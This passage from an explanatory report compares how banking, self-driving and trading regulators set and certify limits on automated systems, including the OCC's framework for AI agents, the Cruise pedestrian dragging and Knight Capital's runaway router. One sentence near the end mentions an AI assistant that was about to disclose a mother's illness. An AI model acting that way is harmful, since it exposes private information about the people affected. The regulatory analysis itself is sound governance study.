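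The agencies also state that non-compliance with the guidance will not result in supervisory criticism. A footnote adds that they may still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. The same footnote cites the agencies' 2021 regulations on the status of guidance, so the statement partly restates an existing position. It still makes it harder for examiners to criticize a bank. If a bank keeps no record of its overrides, the examiner has to show that this is unsafe or breaks a law, and can no longer cite a sentence saying that banks should keep one.

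The 2026 guidance excludes agentic AI and generative AI, which produces text, images or code. It covers other machine-learning models, including most that score loan applications. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

### The agencies' reasons and their critics

The agencies attribute the revision to fifteen years of supervisory experience, comments from the industry and advances in modelling. They want the amount of checking to match the risk. In its news release, the OCC (2026) also cited its efforts to reduce unnecessary burden on banks. There is a reasonable case for matching checks to risk, since an annual review may waste effort on a simple model that hardly changes and may come far too late for one that changes every week. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new guidance, notes that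 the agency had already told small banks in 2025 that they did not have to validate their models every year.

These reasons do not explain the missing passages on boards and overrides. A loan officer can record the reason for an override in a sentence, and tracking the results costs little compared with validating a model. Neither the guidance nor the bulletin says why the agencies removed the passages.

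The agencies say they left out generative and agentic AI because these systems are new and changing quickly. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, objects that bankers now have to sort out many of the problems themselves. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, replies that banks still have to face the risks of these systems. The guidance supports him, since the footnote that excludes these systems also tells banks to use their own risk management and governance to choose suitable controls. But that instruction will be little help to a bank with weak governance. Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, is more optimistic, arguing in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some tools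 for making sure AI systems operate safely.

Those tools depend on how freely examiners can criticise a bank. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reported that in October 2026 Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked regulators to withdraw other recent policies that had made such criticism harder to issue and escalate. She warned that the policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI risks.

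### Supervising AI agents without joint guidance

In April 2026 the agencies said they would issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Such a request asks banks and the public for evidence before regulators decide on rules or guidance. *SR 11-7 Just Wrote Itself Out of the GenAI Conversation* (2026), from the open-source software industry group FINOS, welcomed the exclusion as a chance for banks to influence what came next. In July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), from the consulting firm CRA, still described the request as planned, and the agencies appear not to have issued it by the end of November.

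The agencies had already invited comments in March 2021 on how banks used and controlled machine learning, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies Seek Information on Banks’ Use of AI, Machine Learning* (2021). FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes a separate FDIC request that mentions agentic AI but is about the examination of banks' computer systems.

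By October 2026 the three agencies were asking banks what limits they placed on agents, how they monitored and approved the agents' actions, what kept the agents within their authority and how they could shut the agents down. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) attributes this to unnamed people who spoke to Reuters, and the agencies declined to comment. In September, state supervisors had published their own guide for examiners, which National Law Review's *CSBS Releases Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Framework for State Examiners* (2026) describes as discretionary.

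The OCC then acted alone, announcing a framework for its examiners on 4 November in a bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title is the federal government's new term for artificial intelligence. The framework (OCC, 2026) ties the strength of a bank's controls to the harm an agent could do. A simple agent that follows fixed rules but can start a payment may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. This approach fits the Australian case better than the joint guidance does, since the harm there came from sending out debts automatically based on a crude rule.

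Several parts of the framework correspond to decisions in the refund agent's specification. The law firm Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) explains that a bank may write down an agent's permitted uses in terms it can test. Examiners may then treat any action outside those uses as a control failure, even when the result looks reasonable. Under such a rule, correctly refunding a customer from an account the agent had no permission to use would still be a control failure.

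The OCC's framework distinguishes a person who approves each action beforehand from one who monitors the system and can intervene. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) adds that examiners may ask whether that person has enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. It also notes that a single validation test, the older approach, may not be enough for a system whose answers vary or whose supplier keeps updating it. The riskiest uses get the closest attention, and Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in the highest of four risk tiers and AI-assisted underwriting in the second.

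The OCC's AI framework again gives boards a role, but an optional one. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the board and senior management "may" set a risk appetite for AI, identify accountable executives and receive information on important uses. The framework creates no new requirements, and Steptoe points out that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Still, it discusses the board's part in overseeing AI agents, while the current joint guidance on ordinary lending models contains nothing about the board.

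### Named executives in Britain and draft guidelines in Singapore

CRA describes international approaches to model risk as increasingly divergent, and Britain differs most clearly on accountability. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23), which took effect in May 2024. It applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. The board approves the framework for managing model risk and decides how much of that risk the bank will accept. The bank must identify a suitable senior manager to take overall responsibility for the framework. SS1/23 does not exclude generative AI, and its definition of a model includes qualitative outputs as well as numbers.

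The Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to British banks since March 2016, gives that responsibility legal weight. Regulators approve senior managers before they take up their posts, and each manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a regulatory requirement in a senior manager's area, the regulator can penalise that manager, but it must show that he or she did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position.

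In 2018, TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers could not use them afterward. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to manage a key supplier. The case concerned outsourcing rather than a model, but an executive responsible for a vendor's model could face similar questions.

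Naming an executive does not settle every decision. At a bank that priced houses as Zillow did, the chief risk officer might be responsible for the framework while the head of the business approved the overlay. The bank would still need to set the largest overlay that the head of the business could approve alone.

In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines specifically for AI. The consultation closed on 31 January 2026. The draft applies to all financial institutions and covers generative AI and agents. Boards and senior managers would oversee AI risk. Each institution would keep an inventory of its AI systems and assess them by their potential impact, their complexity and how heavily the institution relies on them. That assessment would determine how strong the controls, including human oversight, needed to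 be. Institutions would have twelve months to comply after the authority issued the final version.

The authority's guidelines are not legally binding, but how well an institution follows them can affect how the authority assesses the institution's risk. Directors therefore have a reason to read them that they do not have for the 2026 American guidance.

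## Operating limits for self-driving cars

A self-driving car may have only seconds to notice that it is approaching one of its limits, compared with the months a bank may have to notice that unemployment is approaching the limit of its lending model. There may also be nobody in the car who can take over. Its developers therefore have to write limits that software can check while the car is moving. Engineers call the full set the *operational design domain*, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the developers designed the system to work. This is a domain boundary in the same sense as the refund agent's, and EU law uses a product's "intended purpose" in a similar way.

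SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers know as J3016, is the usual source of definitions. It sorts driving systems into levels from 0, which has no automation, to 5, which has no limits on where it can drive. At Level 3 the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over when the system signals. A Level 4 system must be able to stop the car without help, and it works only inside the domain it was designed for. Driverless taxis are currently Level 4.

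### Writing a limit

The J3016 standard gives the example of a vehicle that drives only on one military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour. Those limits are easy to check. Another example requires "fair weather", which is harder to check because two engineers could disagree about drizzle. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) objects that J3016 never defines "operating condition" or "restriction", which leaves room for misreading. AVSC, an industry safety consortium, has published a list of variables and definitions that companies can use to describe their operating domains. A usable limit needs a variable, a value and a way of measuring it, such as "less than 4 millimetres of rain an hour, according to the car's rain sensor".

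Even precise limits may leave something out. *Setting AI in context* (Heyn et al., 2022) points out that engineers have no agreed way to argue that a domain description is complete, and that nobody can guarantee any level of safety outside the described domain.

J3016 imposes no requirements, so a company can choose a narrow domain or a wide one, partly for commercial reasons. A taxi company that starts driving in heavy rain gains customers on wet evenings but takes on a risk that its earlier tests did not cover. It should test and approve the wider domain as if it were new. Boeing did not do this when it extended an automated function on the 737 MAX.

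### What the car must do at the boundary

J3016 calls the response to a system failure, or to leaving the domain, the *fallback*. A Level 3 system asks the person to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds. A Level 4 system must carry out the fallback itself and reach a *minimal risk condition*, which J3016 defines as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The car might stop in its lane, pull onto the hard shoulder or drive back to its depot, depending on the fault and the surroundings. Engineers call the movement that brings the car to this condition a *minimal risk manoeuvre*.

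Some changes are too brief to count as leaving the domain. If the lane markings fade for a short stretch, a system that needs them may be able to use a digital map or follow the vehicle ahead. If they stay faded for longer, it has to hand over control or stop. J3016 doesn't specify how long the system can continue without the markings, so the developers have to set that limit.

A car may still be in danger after it stops, for example on a railway crossing. Partly for this reason, *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), a paper on remote driving, avoids the phrase "safe condition". J3016 also warns that a system that can drive may not be able to perform the fallback, so developers have to test the two separately.

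### A shuttle with three limits

In a hypothetical example, a company runs a driverless shuttle around a business park at up to 25 miles an hour, or 11.2 metres a second. The shuttle must stay inside a mapped area, its sensors must be able to see at least 50 metres ahead, and the road must have enough grip for it to brake to a halt within 20 metres.

Engineers express grip as a coefficient of friction, μ. The braking distance in metres is

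speed² ÷ (2 × μ × 9.8)

so stopping within 20 metres requires μ to be at least 0.32. On dry asphalt, where μ is about 0.7, the shuttle stops in 9 metres. On ice, where μ is about 0.1, it needs 64 metres, which is further than it may be able to see.

The shuttle can measure its position and how far it can see, but not the grip of the road ahead. By the time its wheels slip, it is already on the ice, so the developers have to use a proxy, such as air temperature when the road is wet.

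| Limit | How the shuttle checks it | When it responds | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the mapped area | Satellite position, compared with the map | 300 metres before the edge | Ends the trip at the next planned stop |
| Visibility of at least 50 metres | Distance at which its sensors pick up lamp posts on the map | At 70 metres | Slows down, and pulls over before visibility reaches 50 metres |
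| μ of at least 0.32 | Estimate from air temperature and a wet road | Below 3°C on a wet road | Slows to 10 miles an hour, then pulls over |

At 10 miles an hour the shuttle can stop in about 10 metres even on ice, so it slows down before it tries to pull over.

Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 winter shuttle trips meet ice. A rule that stops shuttles below 3°C would stop 18 of those trips, along with 120 that would have met no ice. A 0°C rule would stop only 12 of the icy trips, but just 30 of the others. A developer who wanted the fewest mistakes would choose 0°C, which produces 38 mistakes instead of 122. But that choice lets 90 more ice-free trips run at the risk of sending six more shuttles onto ice. Engineers can supply these counts, but the accountable executive should choose the temperature, within a limit set by the board.

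### The collision in San Francisco

Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors, began running driverless taxis in San Francisco in September 2021. On the night of 2 October 2023, one of them dragged a pedestrian along the street. Much of what the public knows about the incident comes from an investigation that Cruise and General Motors commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Cruise filed the firm's report with one of its regulators, the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but they interviewed no regulators and left questions about the car's safety to engineers.

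At about 9:29 p.m. a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman on a crossing, threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane, and fled. The Cruise car steered right and braked hard but still hit her before stopping. Its software chose a response based on the type of collision. It wrongly registered a side impact, for which it was programmed to pull over out of traffic. The car moved off again with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, at a speed the utilities commission put at 7 miles an hour.

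The car could have travelled further, because Cruise's cars would look for a place to pull over for up to 100 feet or a full block. According to the investigation, chief executive Kyle Vogt said the next day that it was good this one had stopped when it detected interference with a tyre. Cruise had staff in Arizona who could assist its cars remotely, but no one had a chance to override the manoeuvre. The company told regulators that the staff gave no input until the car had come to its final stop.

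### What Cruise told regulators

At 3:45 the next morning, an engineering director posted in the company's emergency channel that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath it. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees, including senior leaders, knew about the dragging before the company briefed regulators later that day.

Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with news reports that blamed their car for the first collision. Staff kept telling reporters that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the woman, even after senior leaders had discussed the dragging. According to notes from a meeting to prepare for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, a company lawyer considered the car's movement after the impact the "biggest issue candidly". The talking points still included the line that Cruise had not identified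 a fault in the car's response.

The briefing team planned to play a 45-second video that showed the whole incident and wait for questions. At the federal meeting, a poor internet connection made the video keep freezing or blacking out, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Much the same happened at the meeting with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had issued Cruise's driverless permits. That afternoon the video played properly for the city's police, fire and transport officials, who immediately noticed the car move a second time and asked about it.

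Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but found no proof that anyone set out to mislead regulators. Cruise had hired the firm, which based this finding about intent mainly on employees' recollections and internal messages. In a November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted submitting a false report about the collision to the federal safety agency and agreed to pay $500,000.

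### The permit, the chief executive and the programme

On 24 October 2023 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. According to the suspension order, as quoted by Quinn Emanuel, the car's behaviour raised concerns that Cruise's vehicles could not respond safely to incidents involving a pedestrian, and the company's silence about the pullover had made it harder for the department to judge the risk. Cruise could still test cars with a human safety driver.

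Cruise then halted driverless service in all its markets and recalled 950 driving systems. In the recall notice, Cruise said it had developed a software update that would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. The utilities commission ordered the company to show why it should not face penalties for giving incomplete information. By January 2024 the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had opened investigations too, Smart Cities Dive reported.

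Vogt resigned in November 2023. General Motors, which according to Fortune (2024) had largely let Cruise run independently, replaced nearly all of Cruise's management, changed Cruise's board and laid off almost a quarter of its nearly 4,000 employees. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

On 3 October, Vogt and Gil West, the chief operating officer, had considered grounding the fleet after the safety and engineering teams asked whether the cars should stay off the road until a software fix was ready. The two executives decided that the data did not justify a shutdown, given the cars' overall safety record. Before the collision, Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. Vogt reportedly called the collision an "edge case".

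That record showed that such collisions were rare, but not what the cars would do in the next one. If the software would misread every collision with a person lying low in front of the car, every car in the fleet had that fault, however rarely it mattered. A stop threshold based only on injuries per million miles would not catch such a fault. Cruise needed a second threshold that a single event could trigger. For example, if any car moved after contact with a person, the fleet would be grounded until engineers could explain why. Quinn Emanuel's account of the meeting mentions neither kind of threshold, so the executives had to decide within a day, under pressure from the press and while Cruise was trying to expand.

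### A failure inside the domain

The Cruise car appears to have stayed within its operational design domain throughout. It was doing its ordinary work on city streets, under a permit that allowed commercial driverless service. The DMV gave two reasons for the suspension, and neither was that the car had left its approved area or conditions. Cruise blamed the system that detects collisions in its recall notice.

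A stricter domain would probably not have helped. Cruise could have kept its cars off busy streets at night, which would have reduced the chance of meeting a pedestrian but left the fault in place. It could also have listed "a person under the car" as a condition outside the domain. But the software did not recognise that condition, and leaving the domain normally triggers a minimal risk manoeuvre, which is what caused the additional harm in this case.

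No list of rules is complete, so an AI system needs a fallback for cases the rules don't cover, but a safe fallback is harder to specify for a car than for a refund agent. The refund agent can hold the payment, which causes a delay but seldom injures anyone. A car can hurt people whether it stops or moves. Its operating limits should therefore allow the fallback only when the car has good evidence that nobody is underneath it or in its way.

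How strong the evidence must be before a car pulls over after a collision depends on the harm that moving it or leaving it could do. Suppose that moving a car with a person trapped beneath it is 1,000 times as harmful as leaving it in a traffic lane for a few minutes. The car should then pull over only if the chance that someone is trapped is below 1 in 1,000. Software that is 99% sure the car has been in a minor side collision should therefore keep it where it is and call for human help.

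Domain boundaries are still useful because they limit how many people a faulty system can affect and keep it out of conditions in which nobody has tested it. They do not show how well the system performs within the boundaries.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* allows the transport secretary to authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself "safely and legally", with nobody controlling it or watching the road ready to step in. Section 1 ties that test to the location and circumstances of the journey, so a car might pass on a motorway and fail in a town centre. Section 4 requires the authorisation to specify the locations and circumstances in which the vehicle passes, so limits that J3016 treats as the developer's own description become part of a legal permission.

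The safety standard comes from a statement of principles that Parliament must approve. Section 2 requires the government to frame those principles so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

Each authorised vehicle must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, a company or other body with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the test. Section 6 requires rules to ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that the entity is of good repute, financially sound and competent. For journeys with nobody in charge inside the vehicle, the government may also license an operator, which must detect and respond to problems during the journey. The entity's role is close to that of a provider and the operator's is close to that of a deployer, and Cruise filled both roles itself.

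Under section 8, the transport secretary can suspend an authorisation without the company's agreement if the vehicle commits a traffic offence, breaches a requirement or no longer passes the test in every authorised location and circumstance. If the secretary only suspects one of these problems, they can suspend the authorisation temporarily while officials investigate. A car that behaved like Cruise's could therefore lose its authorisation even if it stayed on its permitted streets.

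### Criminal liability for safety information

Under the Act, a self-driving entity or licensed operator commits an offence if it gives the government false or misleading information relevant to safety, or withholds safety-relevant information that a rule or official notice requires. Section 24 sets a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The company has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence.

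The maximum sentence rises to 14 years under section 25 if accurate information would have revealed a higher risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone.

Individuals can also be liable. Section 15 allows the government to require each company to nominate a person who is responsible for the information it provides. If the company commits an information offence under section 24, the nominated person is also guilty under section 26, unless they can prove that they took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence to prevent the offence. Other senior managers are guilty under section 27 only if they consented to or connived in the offence.

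Cruise's conduct shows how these provisions might work. A briefing that described the first impact but left out the dragging could count as misleading under section 24, even if officials had not asked about the dragging. Cruise would probably argue that it had tried to show them the full video, and a court would have to decide whether playing it over a failing connection, and saying nothing when it froze, amounted to all due diligence. The aggravated offence in section 25 would not cover the woman's injuries, because they came before the briefing. But Cruise's cars stayed on the road for about three more weeks, and section 25 could have applied if one of them had dragged another person in that time.

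### Implementation in late 2026 and the company's signature

The government has not yet authorised any vehicle under the Act, and cannot do so until the safety principles take effect. It published a draft for consultation on 17 June 2026 and plans to put a final version before Parliament in 2027, according to *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The consultation closed on 9 September. Full implementation, including authorisation, is expected in the second half of 2027, according to the law firm CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. Restrictions on how companies market automated vehicles take effect earlier, on 7 January 2027 (Simmons & Simmons, *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*, 2026).

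Passenger services are further ahead. In June 2025 the Department for Transport said that companies would be able to pilot small taxi-like and bus-like services without a safety driver from spring 2026. On 23 April 2026 Lightwood, a government minister, announced in *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* (2026) that the government was laying the permit regulations before Parliament. The pilot programme began in May, according to Future Transport News' *UK launches consultation on safety principles for self-driving vehicles* (2026). These permits are separate from authorisation, so a vehicle used in a pilot has not necessarily passed the self-driving test.

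The Act's sections on authorisation don't require a chief executive or director to sign the description of where and when a vehicle may drive. The nominated individual comes closest to a signatory, but is responsible for the accuracy of the company's information, not for the decision to operate. Section 15 requires that person's consent but sets no minimum seniority. Unless the regulations add one, a company could nominate a compliance manager who has no power to further restrict where and when the vehicles drive or to take them off the road.

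## Knight Capital and the chief executive's certificate

Since 2011, an American rule has required the chief executive of any broker with direct access to a stock exchange to certify every year that the firm's risk controls comply with it. Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, produced its certificate in March 2012. On 1 August, a fault in its order software ran for 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. Like many AI agents now, the software acted faster than anyone could supervise it, though it used no machine learning.

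### The market access rule

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010. Some brokers were letting customers such as hedge funds send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, in some cases without any checks. In the release that accompanied the rule, the SEC (2010) worked out what one faulty algorithm could do. If it sent 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, and nobody noticed for two minutes, the orders would be worth

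1,000 × 120 × 300 × $20 = $720 million

The rule also covers a broker's trading for itself. The broker must have controls "reasonably designed" to reject any order that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital threshold. The controls must also reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price, size or repetition. They must apply before the order reaches the market, and the broker generally has to run them itself. At least once a year, the broker must review how well they work. The chief executive then certifies that the controls comply and that the review took place.

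Each broker, not the SEC, sets the thresholds for how much of its capital to put at risk, and the rule requires the broker to tie those thresholds to a control that can reject orders.

### The server that Knight missed

Knight's order router, SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the fault to a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on the servers. A counter stopped the function once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, which could no longer stop once it had started.

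In July 2012 Knight prepared for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors that would open on 1 August. Its new code was supposed to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

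From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. The market opened at 9:30. Seven servers handled their orders correctly, but the eighth kept sending orders after customers' purchases and sales were complete. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, the router made 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second, in 397 million shares.

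Knight had no procedure telling its technicians when to disconnect a faulty system, so they looked for the cause while it went on trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off Power Peg on those too. By the end, Knight owned about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold short about $3.15 billion in 74 others, meaning it had sold shares it would have to buy or borrow. The trading also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume.

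### A limit that could not stop an order

Knight's systems put trades they could not match to an open customer order into a holding account, the 33 Account, which had a position limit of $2 million. The unwanted shares began piling up there on 1 August, but Knight had not connected the limit to any control that could block orders.

The firm relied on people watching its main risk monitor, PMON, which showed positions after the trades had happened. PMON raised no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so a viewer had to know each account's limit to see that Knight had passed it. On busy days the display also lagged and became inaccurate. Senior staff saw a large position building in the 33 Account when the market opened, but the account held trades from several sources, and they could not quickly tell where the trades came from.

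| Knight's control | Could it stop an order? | Why it failed on 1 August |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million limit on the 33 Account | No | Nothing connected it to the router |
| PMON screen | No | It showed trades after they happened, without the limits |
| Cap on how far an order's price could be from the market price | Yes | It did not apply to the 212 orders, which arrived before the market opened |
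| Automatic shutdown when losses reached a limit | Yes | It covered only certain strategies in one trading group |

The last row shows that Knight knew how to enforce a limit, since it had already done so for part of its business. The third row shows that an enforced limit can still fail if it measures the wrong thing. Even if the price cap had covered these orders, it would have allowed any number of them at ordinary prices.

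A recorded limit works only if somebody sees the breach, recognises it, has the authority to act and acts in time. Knight's final positions added up to $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit on the 33 Account. If they grew steadily, at almost $2.5 million a second, the account could have passed its limit within the first second.

If Knight had instead set a firm-wide limit of $50 million and its software had refused every order beyond it, trading at the same rate would have reached the limit and stopped after about 20 seconds. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions, so a $50 million position might have cost $3.5 million. If a person had needed five minutes to notice the problem and disconnect the router, the position would have reached about $740 million and the loss about $50 million. These figures are rough because the trading was not steady, but they show why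 Knight needed an automatic block and could not rely on a person watching a screen.

The limit would also have to include orders the router had sent but exchanges had not yet filled. Knight's position limits for some trading groups left these out, much as a limit based only on the houses Zillow already owned would have left out those under contract.

If a broker of Knight's size enforced a firm-wide limit that was too low, it would turn away customers on a busy day, so executives might reasonably prefer a warning for small breaches and a block for large ones. The SEC also suggested comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it, a control that would rarely have had this problem. A router that has bought more shares than the customer ordered is faulty at any dollar amount, so the firm could set this limit without deciding how much risk to accept.

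### The certificate of March 2012

Knight's compliance staff began assessing its controls before July 2011, when brokers first had to comply with the rule. Together with business and technology staff, they concluded that the firm complied. They had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended. They did not ask what would happen if the router malfunctioned, or notice that PMON could not block an order. Their written description of the controls initially left out a trading group that produced a large share of Knight's orders.

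Knight had a warning in October 2011. After a weekend test of its disaster recovery plans, one desk kept using the test data when trading began on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that desk's system and added an item to a checklist, but it did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

Before signing his certificate in March 2012, the chief executive received a report on the reviews, with certificates from eight senior employees. He knew that staff were still revising the description of the controls. He stated in his certificate that Knight had "processes" in place to comply with the rule, but the rule required him to certify that the controls and procedures themselves complied.

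The SEC found the certificate defective because a firm can have a process for complying and still not comply. The retailer with the refund agent could truthfully certify that it has a process for catching wrong refunds even if the process misses most of them. The SEC accepted that the wording was an accident and that the chief executive had not noticed it and believed he was certifying compliance. Correct wording would not have prevented the loss, however, because he would still have signed the certificate, and it would have been false.

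Without admitting or denying the findings, Knight agreed in October 2013 to pay $12 million and hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) called this its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, so it probably gave the firm little extra reason to be careful. The SEC charged the firm but not its chief executive.

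### The first chief executive charged

*Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, explained the fault in Knight's certificate and advised other brokers to check that their own complied. Paul Davis, chief executive and chairman of Wilson-Davis, a small Utah broker, nevertheless signed a 2014 certificate stating that his firm had "processes" to achieve compliance. His 2012 and 2013 certificates had used the same word.

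Davis's failings went well beyond the wording. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Byron B. Barkley and Paul N. Davis* (2016), he was not familiar with the rule, did not know who at the firm was responsible for complying with it and made no reasonable inquiries about the annual review. The review itself was minimal. An assistant to the head trader, Byron Barkley, signed a checklist that included the market access controls without testing them for the traders who used the firm's own money. The firm stated in its manual that it had controls to block orders above its capital thresholds, but it had none for those traders. It checked the thresholds only after trades had gone through, if at all.

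In December 2016 Davis agreed to pay a $25,000 penalty and to commit no further violations. According to the SEC (2016), this was the first time it had charged a broker's chief executive under the certification requirement. Barkley, whose case covered both the missing controls and improper short sales, paid a $50,000 penalty and gave up about $77,000 in profits and interest. Anthony Kerrigone, a former trader whose case concerned only the short sales, paid the same penalty and gave up about $550,000.

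The firm at first contested the charges but settled in April 2017. It accepted a censure and a $75,000 penalty and gave up about $236,000, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Wilson-Davis & Company, Inc* (2017). Like the three men, it neither admitted nor denied the findings.

### Does a signature force inquiry?

Supporters of certificates argue that a chief executive who has to sign will ask questions first. The SEC made this argument in 2010, predicting that certification would bring business and compliance staff into closer contact. Some brokers objected that the reviews and certificates would be costly and take supervisors away from other work. Others wanted the chief risk officer, the chief compliance officer or an outside firm to sign instead. The SEC kept the duty with the chief executive or an equivalent officer because it wanted a firm's most senior management to answer for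 the controls. A compliance officer may understand the controls better than the chief executive but often can't make a profitable trading desk pay for new ones.

Knight's experience supports the critics who expect certification to produce paperwork. Its chief executive had a report and eight certificates from senior colleagues when he signed, yet none of this revealed that the $2 million limit was unconnected. Knight's reviews all started from the same flawed list of controls, and people who rely on one document tend to miss the same things, so a ninth signature would not have helped much. If each of the eight colleagues had independently had an even chance of noticing the gap, the chance of all eight missing it would have been 1 in 256.

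The Davis case gives some support to those who favour the certificate, because his personal duty to certify allowed the SEC to penalise him for failing to ask. Britain's Senior Managers Regime can reach a similar result without an annual certificate, by penalising a manager who did not take reasonable steps. The threat to American chief executives has been mild, though. More than five years passed between the rule taking effect and the first charge, and the penalty was $25,000 for an executive who owned 35% of his firm.

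Personal liability might also make executives defensive. An executive who expects to be punished for faults he knew about has a reason not to order the test that would find them. The SEC reduced that incentive by holding Davis responsible for what he should have known. This approach does less to stop a chief executive from asking lawyers for the vaguest wording the regulator will accept. Knight used the word "processes" by accident, but a cautious lawyer might have chosen it on purpose.

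Two enforcement cases cannot show how often certificates work, because a chief executive who finds an unconnected limit before signing, and has it fixed, never appears in an SEC order. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 applies the same idea on a far larger scale, by requiring the chief executives and finance chiefs of listed American companies to certify their financial reports. But evidence about financial reports would apply only partly to AI, because accounting standards define what a correct report contains and outside auditors check the accounts. Companies have no equally settled standard for deciding when an AI system's controls are good enough.

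### What a chief executive could certify about an AI system

A certificate for AI would be most useful if it covered testable limits. The retailer's chief executive can certify that the payment system blocks refunds above $600, but cannot honestly certify that the refund agent will treat every customer fairly. The certificate could state that on a given date internal audit tried 50 larger refunds through the agent's account and the system rejected them all, which would require the company to run the test. At Knight, a similar test on a copy of the router would have shown that orders kept going out after the 33 Account had passed $2 million.

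The certificate should also list each limit that depends on a person noticing a problem, and how long that person would have to act. Knight's list would have included the $2 million limit on the 33 Account, which relied on the PMON screen, a slow display with no alarm. A chief executive who read that might have asked why the limit depended on someone watching a screen.

An annual certificate can also go out of date quickly. Knight installed the faulty update about four months after its chief executive signed, and some companies change their AI models far more often than every four months. A certificate should lapse when the company changes the system in a way that could affect its limits, as the refund agent's approval lapses when a validity condition fails. The chief executive would not need to sign again for every small repair, because staff could rerun the same tests after each change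 and the certificate would stay valid as long as the system passed.

Some harms have no quantity that software can check in advance. A broker can calculate the dollar value of an order before sending it, but Vals AI's assistant could not have used a similar calculation to detect that it was about to disclose a mother's illness. For such cases, a chief executive could certify which files and recipients the agent can reach, but also certifying the agent's judgement would make the certificate as meaningless as Knight's.

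### Proposals in Congress

American lawmakers proposed several controls on advanced AI in 2026, mostly aimed at companies. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require audits of AI developers and let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced systems to maintain ways to suspend or shut them down. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes both bills but mentions no certificate from a chief executive. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act's independent audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

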